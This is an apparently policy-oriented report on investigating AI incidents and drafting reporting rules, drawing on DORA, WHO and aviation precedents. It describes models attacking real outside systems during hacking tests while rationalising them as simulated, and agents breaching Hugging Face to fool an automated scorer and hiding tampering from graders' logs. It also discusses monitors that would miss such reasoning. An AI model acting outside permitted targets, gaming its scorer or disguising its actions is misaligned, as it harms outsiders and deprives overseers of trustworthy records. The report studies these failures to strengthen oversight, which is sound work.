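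Anthropic also looked for the origin of the faulty reasoning in Mythos 5 and didn't find a definitive root cause, which can happen even in a competent investigation. Examples of the reasoning appeared in training but didn't become more frequent as training went on. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the training tasks directly rewarded the faulty reasoning.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

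When Anthropic disclosed its three hacking-test incidents on 30 July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that connects it to its tools. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was connected by mistake. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

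By 31 August, Anthropic had also named two faults in the models. In its full assessment of 9 September, it called them biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

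Several experiments with Mythos 5 support the change:

- Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.
- At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the test in about 45% of replays.
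- When researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The first comparison is a little unfair, because the copies were answering a direct question and the original model was not. In about a quarter of cases, the original model's reasoning never discussed whether the system was real. The second experiment is more convincing. If a false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the harmful actions, and it barely did. The third result shows that the belief still had some effect.

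Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The same open internet connection had therefore exposed at least two different faults.

AISI's incident is further evidence against a purely operational explanation. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, so a mistaken connection can't explain these actions.

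The first explanation was more incomplete than wrong. Anthropic still believes that the July incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended, so fixing the connection was necessary. But if the company had stopped there, it would have had no fix for tests that need internet access and would have missed a weakness in its monitoring. One of its new monitors, which reads models' reasoning afterward, would have overlooked the Mythos 5 incident because it, like the model, would have accepted the argument that everything was simulated.

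The later work also gave Anthropic a way to measure its corrections. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is a real improvement, but it does not solve the problem, and it is uncertain how well the numbers apply to real systems. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

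### Why investigations stop early

"Misconfiguration" is easy to accept as a complete answer because people who work in software have often seen a wrong setting cause trouble. Anthropic found a similar problem in its checks on training tasks, where human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in use.

Teams also stop at a cause they know how to fix. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) and found that many investigations ended at a cause that had a practical remedy. An AI investigation may likewise stop at an open internet connection, which a developer can close in a day, and never reach the model's biased reasoning, which nobody yet has a reliable way to remove.

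A cause outside the company is also a convenient place to stop investigating. Anthropic's partner had built the faulty test environment, and OpenAI's agents had used unknown flaws in another company's software. Either developer could have ended its inquiry there without saying anything false. Anthropic instead chose its corrections as if the responsibility were its own. This is a good habit, because a company can always ask why its own checks didn't catch a supplier's mistake.

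Finally, an investigation may end because time or money runs out. Researchers from METR and Redwood originally had two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts and finished with about 1,300. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed much of the others' work. If the study had ended on schedule, they would probably have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

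### A rule for stopping

The decision to continue can use the same comparison as the decision to start, applied only to the next step. The step is worth taking if

p × e × q × H > the cost of the step and of any fix,

where q and H are the chance and size of the harm, as before, p is now the chance that the step leads to a better correction, and e is the share of the remaining risk that this correction would remove.

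In the booking case, the $8,000 investigation passes this test even after the engineer has corrected the address. If the team then withdraws the test agents' live passwords, and the chance of $2 million of damage falls from 1% to 0.1%, the remaining expected harm is $2,000. Another $3,000 of work would then be a waste even if it were certain to succeed. The team can therefore stop when q × H is less than the cost of the next step, without needing to know p or e.

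This rule is weak because it depends on q, and someone who wants to close the case can always guess a low number. The team should therefore also ask whether the same kind of event could still happen if every correction so far worked perfectly. "The same kind" has to refer to what the system did, such as a test agent acting on a live system. If it refers to the immediate cause, such as a wrong address in a settings file, correcting the address will always seem enough.

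If the event could not recur, the team can close the case once it has checked the corrections. If it could, the team should write down how, and what it would take to prevent it, and someone outside the team should have to agree before the work stops. If nobody knows, finding out is usually the best next step. In the booking case, the event could still recur after the team corrects the address, because any agent that finds the live system can still log in. After the team withdraws the passwords, there is no known way for it to recur.

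For Anthropic, the answer was still yes after it sealed the tests, because a model could attack an outsider in any test that needed internet access, and after it searched its training records, because the search found no definitive cause. A company in this position can suspend the search and rely on other safeguards, but it shouldn't mark the case as solved. It can reopen the case if the behaviour returns or a better method appears. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic had resumed most of its paused training by the end of August but was holding back some high-risk tasks until staff could review them by hand or better monitoring was ready. Nobody has tested this stopping rule on real AI investigations, and its usefulness depends on the outside reviewer being willing to say no.

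### What outside investigators added

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm also held most of the evidence. Outsiders can therefore investigate only what the company lets them see. Three groups with very different access investigated the Hugging Face breach.

| | OpenAI's own staff | CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
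|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, training records, millions of past runs | Not described | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine OpenAI researchers, but not the main model |
| Scope | Security, model behaviour, training | Checking key findings and advising on changes | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour |
| Main findings | Technical sequence, impossible tasks, rewards for cheating | Not separate from OpenAI's | How about 1,200 agents cooperated and why about 700 joined the attack |
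| Left open | Whether different training would have prevented the breach | Which findings it checked | Origins in training, quality of OpenAI's response |

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to assist its outside lawyers. OpenAI says CrowdStrike validated key findings, but this is hard for anyone else to assess. Work done for lawyers is often legally privileged, so its details may never become public.

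METR and Redwood's researchers published a separate report that differs from OpenAI's on two important points. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. The outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. If that is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive for the attack. OpenAI also reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while the outside researchers counted successful disguises in about 7% of the transcripts. The two may be using different definitions of a successful disguise, but the discrepancy matters to anyone relying on those transcripts as evidence. Neither report resolves the differences, because METR and Redwood's researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication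 and had agreed not to assess its claims.

The researchers were not fully independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that they disclosed in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, in making judgements while drafting, they took into account the risk that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

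The researchers had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the breach. These agents sometimes overlooked data or invented differences, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers found no case of deliberate deception but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

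Outside scrutiny can also help before it produces any findings. While Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR in August, it came across a group of tests that its first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. The report on Anthropic that it released in November was a separate study of how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

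AISI was in a stronger position than METR because it had run the tests itself and had its own records. AISI (2026) first published a report on the incident and its response, then spent more than two months studying the model's behaviour in a separate investigation. This let it publish quickly without treating the first explanation as final. Anthropic analysed the incident independently and published its study on the same day as AISI's second one. The two studies agree that Mythos 5's behaviour was at fault, but AISI couldn't trace that behaviour back to training because it relied mainly on simulations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, only the developer can investigate why a model came to behave as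 it did.

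## Writing the trigger of a reporting rule

Most of these investigations began after an AI system had already affected someone outside the company. A reporting rule can make a developer investigate sooner, but only for events that meet its trigger. The drafter has to decide which events count, which systems the rule covers and when the deadline starts to run. Each choice can fail in fairly predictable ways, so the drafter can tell the regulator in advance what signs of failure to look for.

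### Events that count without harm

A drafter can list events that companies must report whatever their consequences, so that reporting doesn't depend on luck. The International Health Regulations, for example, require a country to immediately notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. According to a WHO brief, a case must be notified "irrespective of the context in which it occurs". Health ministries don't have to predict how far the disease will spread, because the drafters decided in advance that any case is serious enough to report.

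For a second group of diseases, which can spread quickly across borders, a country must assess every event but notifies WHO only if the event meets at least two of four criteria. *Global Public Health Security* lists these as a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A rule for AI could copy this structure, with a short list of events to report at once and a longer list of events to assess.

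The AI lists are harder to write because no test can confirm that a model deceived anyone, in the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require reports of stolen model weights and of models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Stolen weights are fairly easy to recognise, but two engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether a model was resisting shutdown. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that a trigger shouldn't depend on facts that the report is supposed to produce. An item is easier to apply if it describes an action the log records, such as an agent using a password on a system outside its permitted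 set, or switching off its own logging.

Words about intent cause particular trouble in a trigger. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets DORA's thresholds, makes an incident at a critical service reportable if it involves successful "malicious and unauthorised access" that may lead to data losses. The hotel-booking agent's login was arguably unauthorised but hardly malicious, so a bank in the hotel's position could spend weeks arguing over whether this trigger applied.

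Gomez and colleagues suggest three conditions that together justify reporting before any harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The booking login doesn't meet the second condition, so it belongs on the longer list. Serious incidents that match none of a list's items will show that the list is out of date. An item that is too loose will produce most of the reports, and officials will stop reading them.

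### Harm that could have happened

A list can't include events nobody has thought of, so a rule also needs a way to cover events based on the harm they could have done. DORA does this for cyber threats, treating a threat as significant if it could affect critical functions or other firms, is very likely to materialise, and could then meet certain thresholds for a major incident. Firms can choose whether to notify the authorities of these threats.

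The high-probability condition would exclude many of the AI events that matter most. An agent with access to payment accounts and a 2% chance of causing a $200 million loss would not meet it. A threshold based on expected loss would include that agent, but it depends on an estimate of the probability, which a manager reluctant to report can easily lower.

It would be easier to check whether serious harm would have followed if one more thing had gone differently, such as one safeguard failing or the agent receiving a different ordinary task. The booking agent's case meets this test because its next task could have been to cancel reservations. Allowing only one change stops people from turning any event into a disaster by imagining a long chain of accidents, but they will still disagree about what counts as one change. A regulator could measure this disagreement by sending the same ten tickets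 to several companies. It should be suspicious if one company's estimates of potential harm cluster just below the threshold.

### Several measures instead of one sum

Apart from the malicious access described above, an incident is "major" under DORA, and therefore reportable, if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of these six thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; or more than 10% of a day's usual transactions; or several similar tests |
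| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of important business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical service |
| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data | A loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

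The thresholds are much lower than those in AI laws, and staff can check several of them on the first day. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Duration and the numbers of clients and transactions affected triggered most reports. Firms reported no cost or less than €1,000 for half of the incidents, so by their figures a rule based only on money would have missed at least half.

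Those figures are probably too low. The authorities suspect that some firms left out staff time spent on incidents, which they were supposed to count, and another 15% left the cost field blank. DORA's total also includes forensic and legal work, so a careful investigation can push an incident's cost over €100,000. This matters less than it did for American pipelines, because under DORA cost alone never makes an incident major.

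Requiring an incident to meet two thresholds can leave large losses unreported. A €5 million loss from a few accounts in one country, fixed within an hour and kept out of the press, could meet only the cost threshold. Numerical thresholds also don't guarantee consistent reporting. For a long period in 2025, one firm applied the criteria differently from everyone else, which raised the number of incidents reported for its whole sector.

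### Adding up events with a shared cause

A company can avoid reporting a recurring problem if it counts each incident separately and each falls below the threshold. Under DORA, incidents that are individually minor count together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month. The Commission counts them together because repeated incidents can indicate serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

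The word "apparent" matters because a company that had to prove a shared cause could avoid reporting by not investigating. Even with that word in the rule, two teams may record the same fault differently, one as "user error" and the other as "timeout". Until somebody knows the cause, it is safer to group events by what the system did and which component did it. A regulator should worry if a company records a different cause, or no cause, for nearly all of its small incidents.

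The six-month window can also miss a fault that causes damage slowly, because the losses in any one window may never reach the threshold. A rule can help catch such faults by counting events as well as money, for example by requiring a short inquiry after the third event of the same kind, however small the losses.

### A rate measured against a tolerance

Some harms have no clear beginning, such as bad advice that a chatbot gives to a small share of its users every week. For these, a drafter can set a tolerance, which is a rate of harm above which the company must report. Gomez and colleagues take the idea from finance, where banks compare fraud losses with a baseline and the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable.

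Tolerances only work if companies count the same thing. OpenAI has counted users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap, but a regulator couldn't compare them or apply one tolerance to both.

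A rate also needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. If reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using the systems twice as much (Santoro, 2026, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*). Regulators can count crashes per mile for driverless cars, but few other uses of AI have such a convenient unit.

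The numerator is no easier to estimate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which represented two cases, and twelve for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, partly because three entries were composite accounts. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That is sensible for researchers, but a reporting rule that allowed it would reward companies for measuring badly. A company that can't estimate its rate should have to report that it can't and what it would need to do so.

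A company can also stay within a tolerance by changing how it classifies conversations. If the rate falls in the month the definition changes, the regulator should ask the company to report both the old measure and the new one for a while.

### Training, evaluation and internal use

A rule that applies only after a product's release will miss incidents from the period when developers run their strongest models with the fewest restrictions. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during a test was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to remain the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, so the gap between what insiders and outsiders know could grow.

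If a reporting rule covers tests, its trigger should apply to actions outside the test's permitted targets and to attempts to alter the test's records or controls. A model in a hacking test is supposed to hack its intended target, so if every successful attack were reportable, officials would receive thousands of reports of tests going to plan. A company would have to write down the permitted targets before the test starts, which would be useful even without a reporting rule.

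Who must report matters as much. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the computing-power thresholds in current American laws can't account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. They also want reporting to extend along the supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens to it.

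Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. If victims, researchers or journalists keep describing AI events that no company had a duty to report, that will be a sign that coverage is too narrow.

### When the clock starts

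Suppose a rule allows 15 days to report, and the booking agent logs in on day 0. The monitor flags the login on day 1. The engineer closes the ticket, but a colleague reopens it on day 30 and confirms that the agent had a working password for the live system.

| The clock starts at | Report due | How a company could avoid the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Never, since there was none | It wouldn't need to |
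| Knowledge | Day 45 | Leave the ticket closed |
| Reasonable suspicion | Day 16 | Describe the alert so that it looks ordinary |
| The point when it should have known | Day 16, even if nobody opens the alert | Have no monitor |

A reporting deadline that runs from the time of harm never starts for a near-miss, and it can expire before anyone notices the damage. Running it from when the company learns of the incident seems fairer, since nobody can report what they don't know, but then the company can delay the deadline by delaying its investigation, and if nobody ever investigates, the deadline never starts. California's law and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which allows seven days from discovery, both have this weakness.

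International health reporting has a similar problem, because a country's 24 hours to notify WHO start only after its own assessment of the event. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed amendments that would limit the assessment to 48 hours after the responsible office receives the relevant information (WHO, 2023). Russia and Malaysia proposed a similar limit.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a firm to send its first notice under DORA within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the firm takes longer than 24 hours to classify the incident as major, it must send the notice within four hours of doing so. This is fair to a firm whose incident grows slowly, but it also helps one that puts off the decision. Each notice must include the time of detection, so a supervisor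 can at least see which firms regularly take weeks to classify an incident.

Reasonable suspicion is the best starting point for most AI events. The planned US rule on cyberattacks uses a similar standard. A rule can make suspicion less subjective by listing facts that always count as grounds for it, such as a high-severity alert, a complaint from an affected outsider or a credential used on the wrong system.

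Under a "should have known" standard, the clock starts when a reasonably careful developer in the same position would have known about the incident, so the rule also covers a company that ignores evidence of one. The risk is outcome bias, because a regulator will usually apply the standard after something has gone badly wrong. It would be fairer to set a few markers in advance, such as a rule that a company counts as knowing about any high-severity alert it has left unread for two days.

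The "should have known" standard could also discourage monitoring, since a company without a monitor can't be faulted for ignoring its alerts. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with reporting duties that depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company benefits from doing a poor one or none. A "should have known" clock therefore needs a minimum monitoring requirement, and someone has to keep it up to date.

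### Early notices and later findings

Starting the clock early is reasonable only if the first report can be short. Under DORA, a firm's first notice must describe the incident and how the firm discovered it, but must give the incident's origin only if that information is available. A fuller intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notice, and a final report with the root causes is due within a month of the latest intermediate report. A firm can also withdraw the "major" classification if it turns out to be wrong, which makes an early notice less of a commitment.

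Companies can neglect the later stages once the urgency has passed. About 15% of the major incidents notified in 2025 had no final report by 5 February 2026. Some of those investigations may have been legitimately open, and the authorities plan to follow up on overdue cases. In the published results, half of the incidents have "system failure/malfunction" as a cause, which gives other firms little idea of what to fix. If the final reports an AI regulator receives give causes this vague, companies are probably completing the form without finding root causes.

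For near-misses, a short mandatory inquiry would be more useful than an immediate report. The rule could give a company five working days to establish what the system did, what prevented harm, whether it had happened before and what would prevent it from happening again. Facts visible on the first day should trigger the inquiry, because if the trigger depended on facts found later, a company could avoid the inquiry by not looking for them. If each inquiry took one person a day of work, twenty a month would occupy about one full-time employee.

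Staff may treat the inquiry as a formality. A regulator could suspect this if every inquiry takes exactly the minimum time and ends with "no further action", particularly if the same kind of event keeps happening. Requiring one piece of evidence for each answer, such as the result of a search for earlier cases, makes a superficial inquiry easier to spot.

### A duty to keep the evidence

A reporting rule can't work if the records are gone, so the duty to preserve them should begin with the alert, before anyone repairs the system or decides whether the event is reportable. That decision may depend on what the records contain.

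GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. This could include the records investigators use to test possible causes and a record of any changes staff made during the repair. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source, which would help a victim find out whose agent had entered its systems.

An alert can't protect the records of an event that nobody notices, so companies also have to keep ordinary records for a minimum period. Most of the visa applications went unnoticed for about 13 months, and a rule that required developers to keep test records for 18 months would have covered that delay. Customers' conversations usually contain more personal information than test records, so a shorter period for them may be a reasonable compromise with privacy. If reports often give the cause as unknown because logs are missing, the period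 is too short or companies are not following the rule.

### Five events under one draft rule

Consider a draft rule with five triggers, and five invented events:

- A typing error that can't recur leads a hotel group's agent to misprice rooms, and the refunds cost $1.2 million.
- A double-booking fault costs sixty hotels $20,000 each over five months.
- A test agent gets into payment accounts outside its permitted set and does nothing there.
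- An agent with permission to make payments tries to send $3 million to the wrong supplier, and a payment limit blocks it.
- A health chatbot's advice to stop taking prescribed medicine becomes more common, rising over nine months from 2 to 3 in every 10,000 conversations.

A threshold of $1 million for a single event covers only the typing error, the least informative event. The table shows what each further trigger adds.

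| Trigger | Event it adds | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| One loss above $1 million | Mispriced rooms | When the estimated refunds pass $1 million |
| Losses with the same apparent cause that total more than $1 million in six months | Double bookings | At the 51st loss, in the fifth month |
| Listed action: an agent acts outside its permitted systems | Payment accounts | On the first day |
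| More than $1 million of harm if one more thing had gone differently | Blocked payment | On the first day, once someone has made the judgement |
| More than 2.5 harmful conversations in 10,000 | Medical advice | When the measured rate passes 2.5 |

The shared-cause trigger applies late. If the company had to hold an inquiry after the third double booking, it would have lost only $60,000 by then and could still avoid up to $1.14 million in damage. If the same sixty losses were spread evenly over two years, any six months would contain about fifteen of them, worth $300,000, so the trigger based on money would never apply, but the one based on the third event still would.

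Access to payment accounts probably also meets the fourth trigger, since the agent's next task could have been to move money, but listing it separately avoids a dispute over whether it does. The blocked payment isn't on the list because the agent was using a system it had permission to use, so a company that looked only for boundary violations could miss it. The payment limit worked, and the inquiry may reasonably conclude that one working safeguard is enough for mistakes of this kind.

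Whether the company can detect a rise in harmful medical advice depends on how many conversations it reviews. If it reviews 10,000 a month, it should expect two harmful ones at the lower rate and three at the higher, and chance alone could easily produce five. If it reviews a million, the expected number rises from 200 to 300, while chance usually moves the count by only about 14. The rule must therefore set a minimum sample as well as a rate. It also needs a limit on the total number of harmful conversations, because if the chatbot's use tripled and the rate stayed the same, three times as many people would receive bad advice without triggering a report.

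### GovAI's proposals and the objections

In September 2026, GovAI proposed covering near-misses and internal events, with independent investigations of any that are serious enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had raised the main objections to such a broad scope four months earlier in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones, that vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently, and that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near-misses.

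There is good evidence for the first two objections. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested WHO's four criteria on 175 past disease events. One investigator applied the criteria using what people knew at the time, and three experts judged afterwards which events had been of international concern. The criteria picked out 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, but also 80 of the other 129.

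Whether that is too many false alarms depends on how many reports arrive. If an AI rule had the same proportions and officials spent two hours on each report, twenty reports a month would include about 13 unimportant ones and waste 26 hours. Two thousand reports a month would waste roughly 2,600 hours, or a month's work for 16 people. Edelstein and colleagues considered the false alarms acceptable because missing a real emergency would be far worse and because countries seldom used the criteria. The second reason wouldn't apply to an AI regulator that received many reports.

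The study also supports the complaint about vague words. The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was "serious" only 49.7% of the time and on whether it was "unusual" 58.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for international spread and 96% for restrictions on travel or trade. Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of predicting an outbreak rather than from vague wording. Still, the federal definition of a control incident depends on the word "significant", which seems much closer in vagueness to "serious" than to "travel restrictions".

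The case for leaving near-misses to voluntary channels is weaker. The Forum's members agreed to share safety information in March 2025, and the Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had signed it, and some of their models' actions against outsiders still took months to come to light. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, so it may not be a fair test of voluntary near-miss reporting. Even so, a voluntary channel gives companies little reason to look for near-misses, and they can share only the ones they find.

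Cost to small firms is a better objection. A threshold based on a share of clients can be harsh on them. A firm with 200 clients reaches a 10% threshold when an incident affects 20 of them, while a bank with five million clients reaches the absolute limit of 100,000 at 2%. DORA exempts the smallest firms from the monthly check for repeated incidents. An AI rule could do the same, and could let a small business that only uses an agent send a short notice and leave the inquiry to the developer. But a small firm can run a powerful agent, so exempting it completely would leave out some of the events that Matias and Zhang worry about.

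Staff may also call an event an "anomaly" if calling it a "near-miss" creates a day's work. The duty to report should therefore depend on recorded facts, such as which account the agent used, and not on the label staff choose. A regulator can check labels against those facts by sampling closed tickets. If the number of near-misses falls while the number of anomalies rises, staff are probably relabeling similar events.

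### Tiers, examples and review dates

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all reportable events alike. Arnold and Llerena suggest applying light duties broadly and burdensome disclosure requirements more narrowly, and a rule could do this with three tiers.

| Tier | Events | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A listed action that affects outsiders or is still going on; a loss above $1 million, single or combined; a breached tolerance | Short notice within 72 hours, findings later |
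| Inquiry | Other listed actions; near-misses one change away from serious harm; the third event of the same kind | Inquiry within five working days, included in a quarterly summary |
| Record | Other real events in which an AI system broke a limit | Keep the evidence and allow officials to sample it |

The tiers also answer the Forum's objection that short deadlines can assume a finished root-cause analysis, since no first notice requires one.

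Worked examples can help people apply the wording more consistently. WHO's rules include them, and an AI regulator could publish twenty short cases with the correct tier and the reason for each. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend working through real incidents to find terms that are hard to apply, then agreeing on measurable substitutes before the next incident. A rule might replace "significant" with "any action that changed data, spent money or used a credential outside the permitted systems".

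Review dates would let the regulator remove items that people no longer learn from and add new ones. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to make such changes because the most useful reports concern events that aren't yet understood. A review after the first year, and then every two years, would be reasonable while AI agents are changing so quickly.

The tiers still give companies a reason not to look very hard, which is a serious weakness. If an inquiry finds that an event affected an outsider, the event moves up a tier and the company must send a notice. Keeping the first notice short weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. Examples can also mislead, because a busy engineer may close an alert that doesn't resemble any of them. A review has to rely on the reports companies have sent, so if they have sent none about a listed event in a year, the regulator can't tell whether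 the event is rare or staff have stopped recording it.

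## Protections, penalties and checks that encourage investigation

A developer that investigates candidly may produce evidence that its opponents can use against it. During an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors disclosed this, and the state then used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, write that the state agency would never have known of the violations without the company's own work.

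AI developers have the same worry. OpenAI admitted that early signals "should have" led to a faster response before the Hugging Face breach. That admission is useful to engineers at other companies, but also to California's lawyers in their suit against OpenAI.

### Four kinds of protection

Lawmakers can reduce this risk through several measures that do different things. People often call all of them a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for those who report or investigate under stated conditions.

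| Protection | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Publication of the report or the reporter's name | Fines and lawsuits based on other evidence |
| Immunity from penalty | A fine or suspension by the regulator | Claims for compensation by victims |
| Privilege for the analysis | Use of the investigators' reasoning in court | Use of logs, emails and other original records |
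| Reduced fine | Part of the regulator's fine | The rest of the fine, and claims by victims |

In the earlier calculation of when investigating is worthwhile, K was the extra exposure that comes from knowing about a fault. Confidentiality reduces the part of K that comes from publicity, privilege the part from lawsuits, and immunity or a lower fine the part from regulators. K also includes launch delays, which none of these protections shorten, so it won't fall to zero.

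*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Read literally, this protection is fairly narrow, because a developer whose agent cancelled three hundred reservations would still be liable for the cancellations.

### Aviation and the person who reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals who report mistakes. A pilot can report a mistake to NASA, which removes names before it shares the report and has no power to punish anyone. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't use these reports to enforce its rules, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot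 reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a pilot who wasn't qualified to fly.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) compare 11 reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* and list only this one as protecting reporters from the regulator's own penalties. They write that the approach has significantly improved aviation's safety culture. Their source is a report by the programme's own director, and that report is better evidence of how the system works than of how much good it has done.

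The engineer who closed the booking agent's ticket has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear a manager than a regulator. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 on aviation is a closer precedent because it restricts employers as well as governments. Pilots, maintenance engineers and others must report listed events within 72 hours and can report other events voluntarily. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional infringements that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Staff lose the protection if they committed wilful misconduct or seriously disregarded an obvious risk.

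Besides protecting people who report, the regulation requires airlines and other organisations to analyse their reports. If the analysis identifies a safety risk, the organisation must send the authorities any preliminary results within 30 days and should normally send final results within three months. California's SB 53 does not require a similar analysis.

### Hospitals and the privilege for analysis

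The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals protect their analysis of an error by sending it to a patient safety organisation, which collects analyses from many hospitals and looks for patterns. A patient who sues generally can't obtain the analysis or use it in court. This protection doesn't cover medical records, bills or other original documents, even if the hospital sends copies of them to the safety organisation. A judge in a criminal case can release an analysis if it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

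Courts have had to distinguish facts from analysis. In 2017, Florida's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold adverse incident reports that state law required it to make.

If a similar law covered AI, a hotel suing over cancelled bookings could obtain the agent's logs, the login records and the original ticket, but not the team's later memo about what went wrong and who might have prevented it.

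Evidence that the investigators create is harder to classify. A patient's lawyer can ask another doctor to read the medical record and give an independent opinion. But much of what Anthropic knows about Mythos 5's behaviour comes from replays, which an outsider can't repeat without access to the model. If the law treated the replays as protected analysis, victims would lose some of the best evidence. It would be fairer to treat the measured results as facts and protect only the team's opinions about them. A developer might then run fewer replays, so a court should also be able to appoint an expert to run them.

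### What companies disclosed to the EPA

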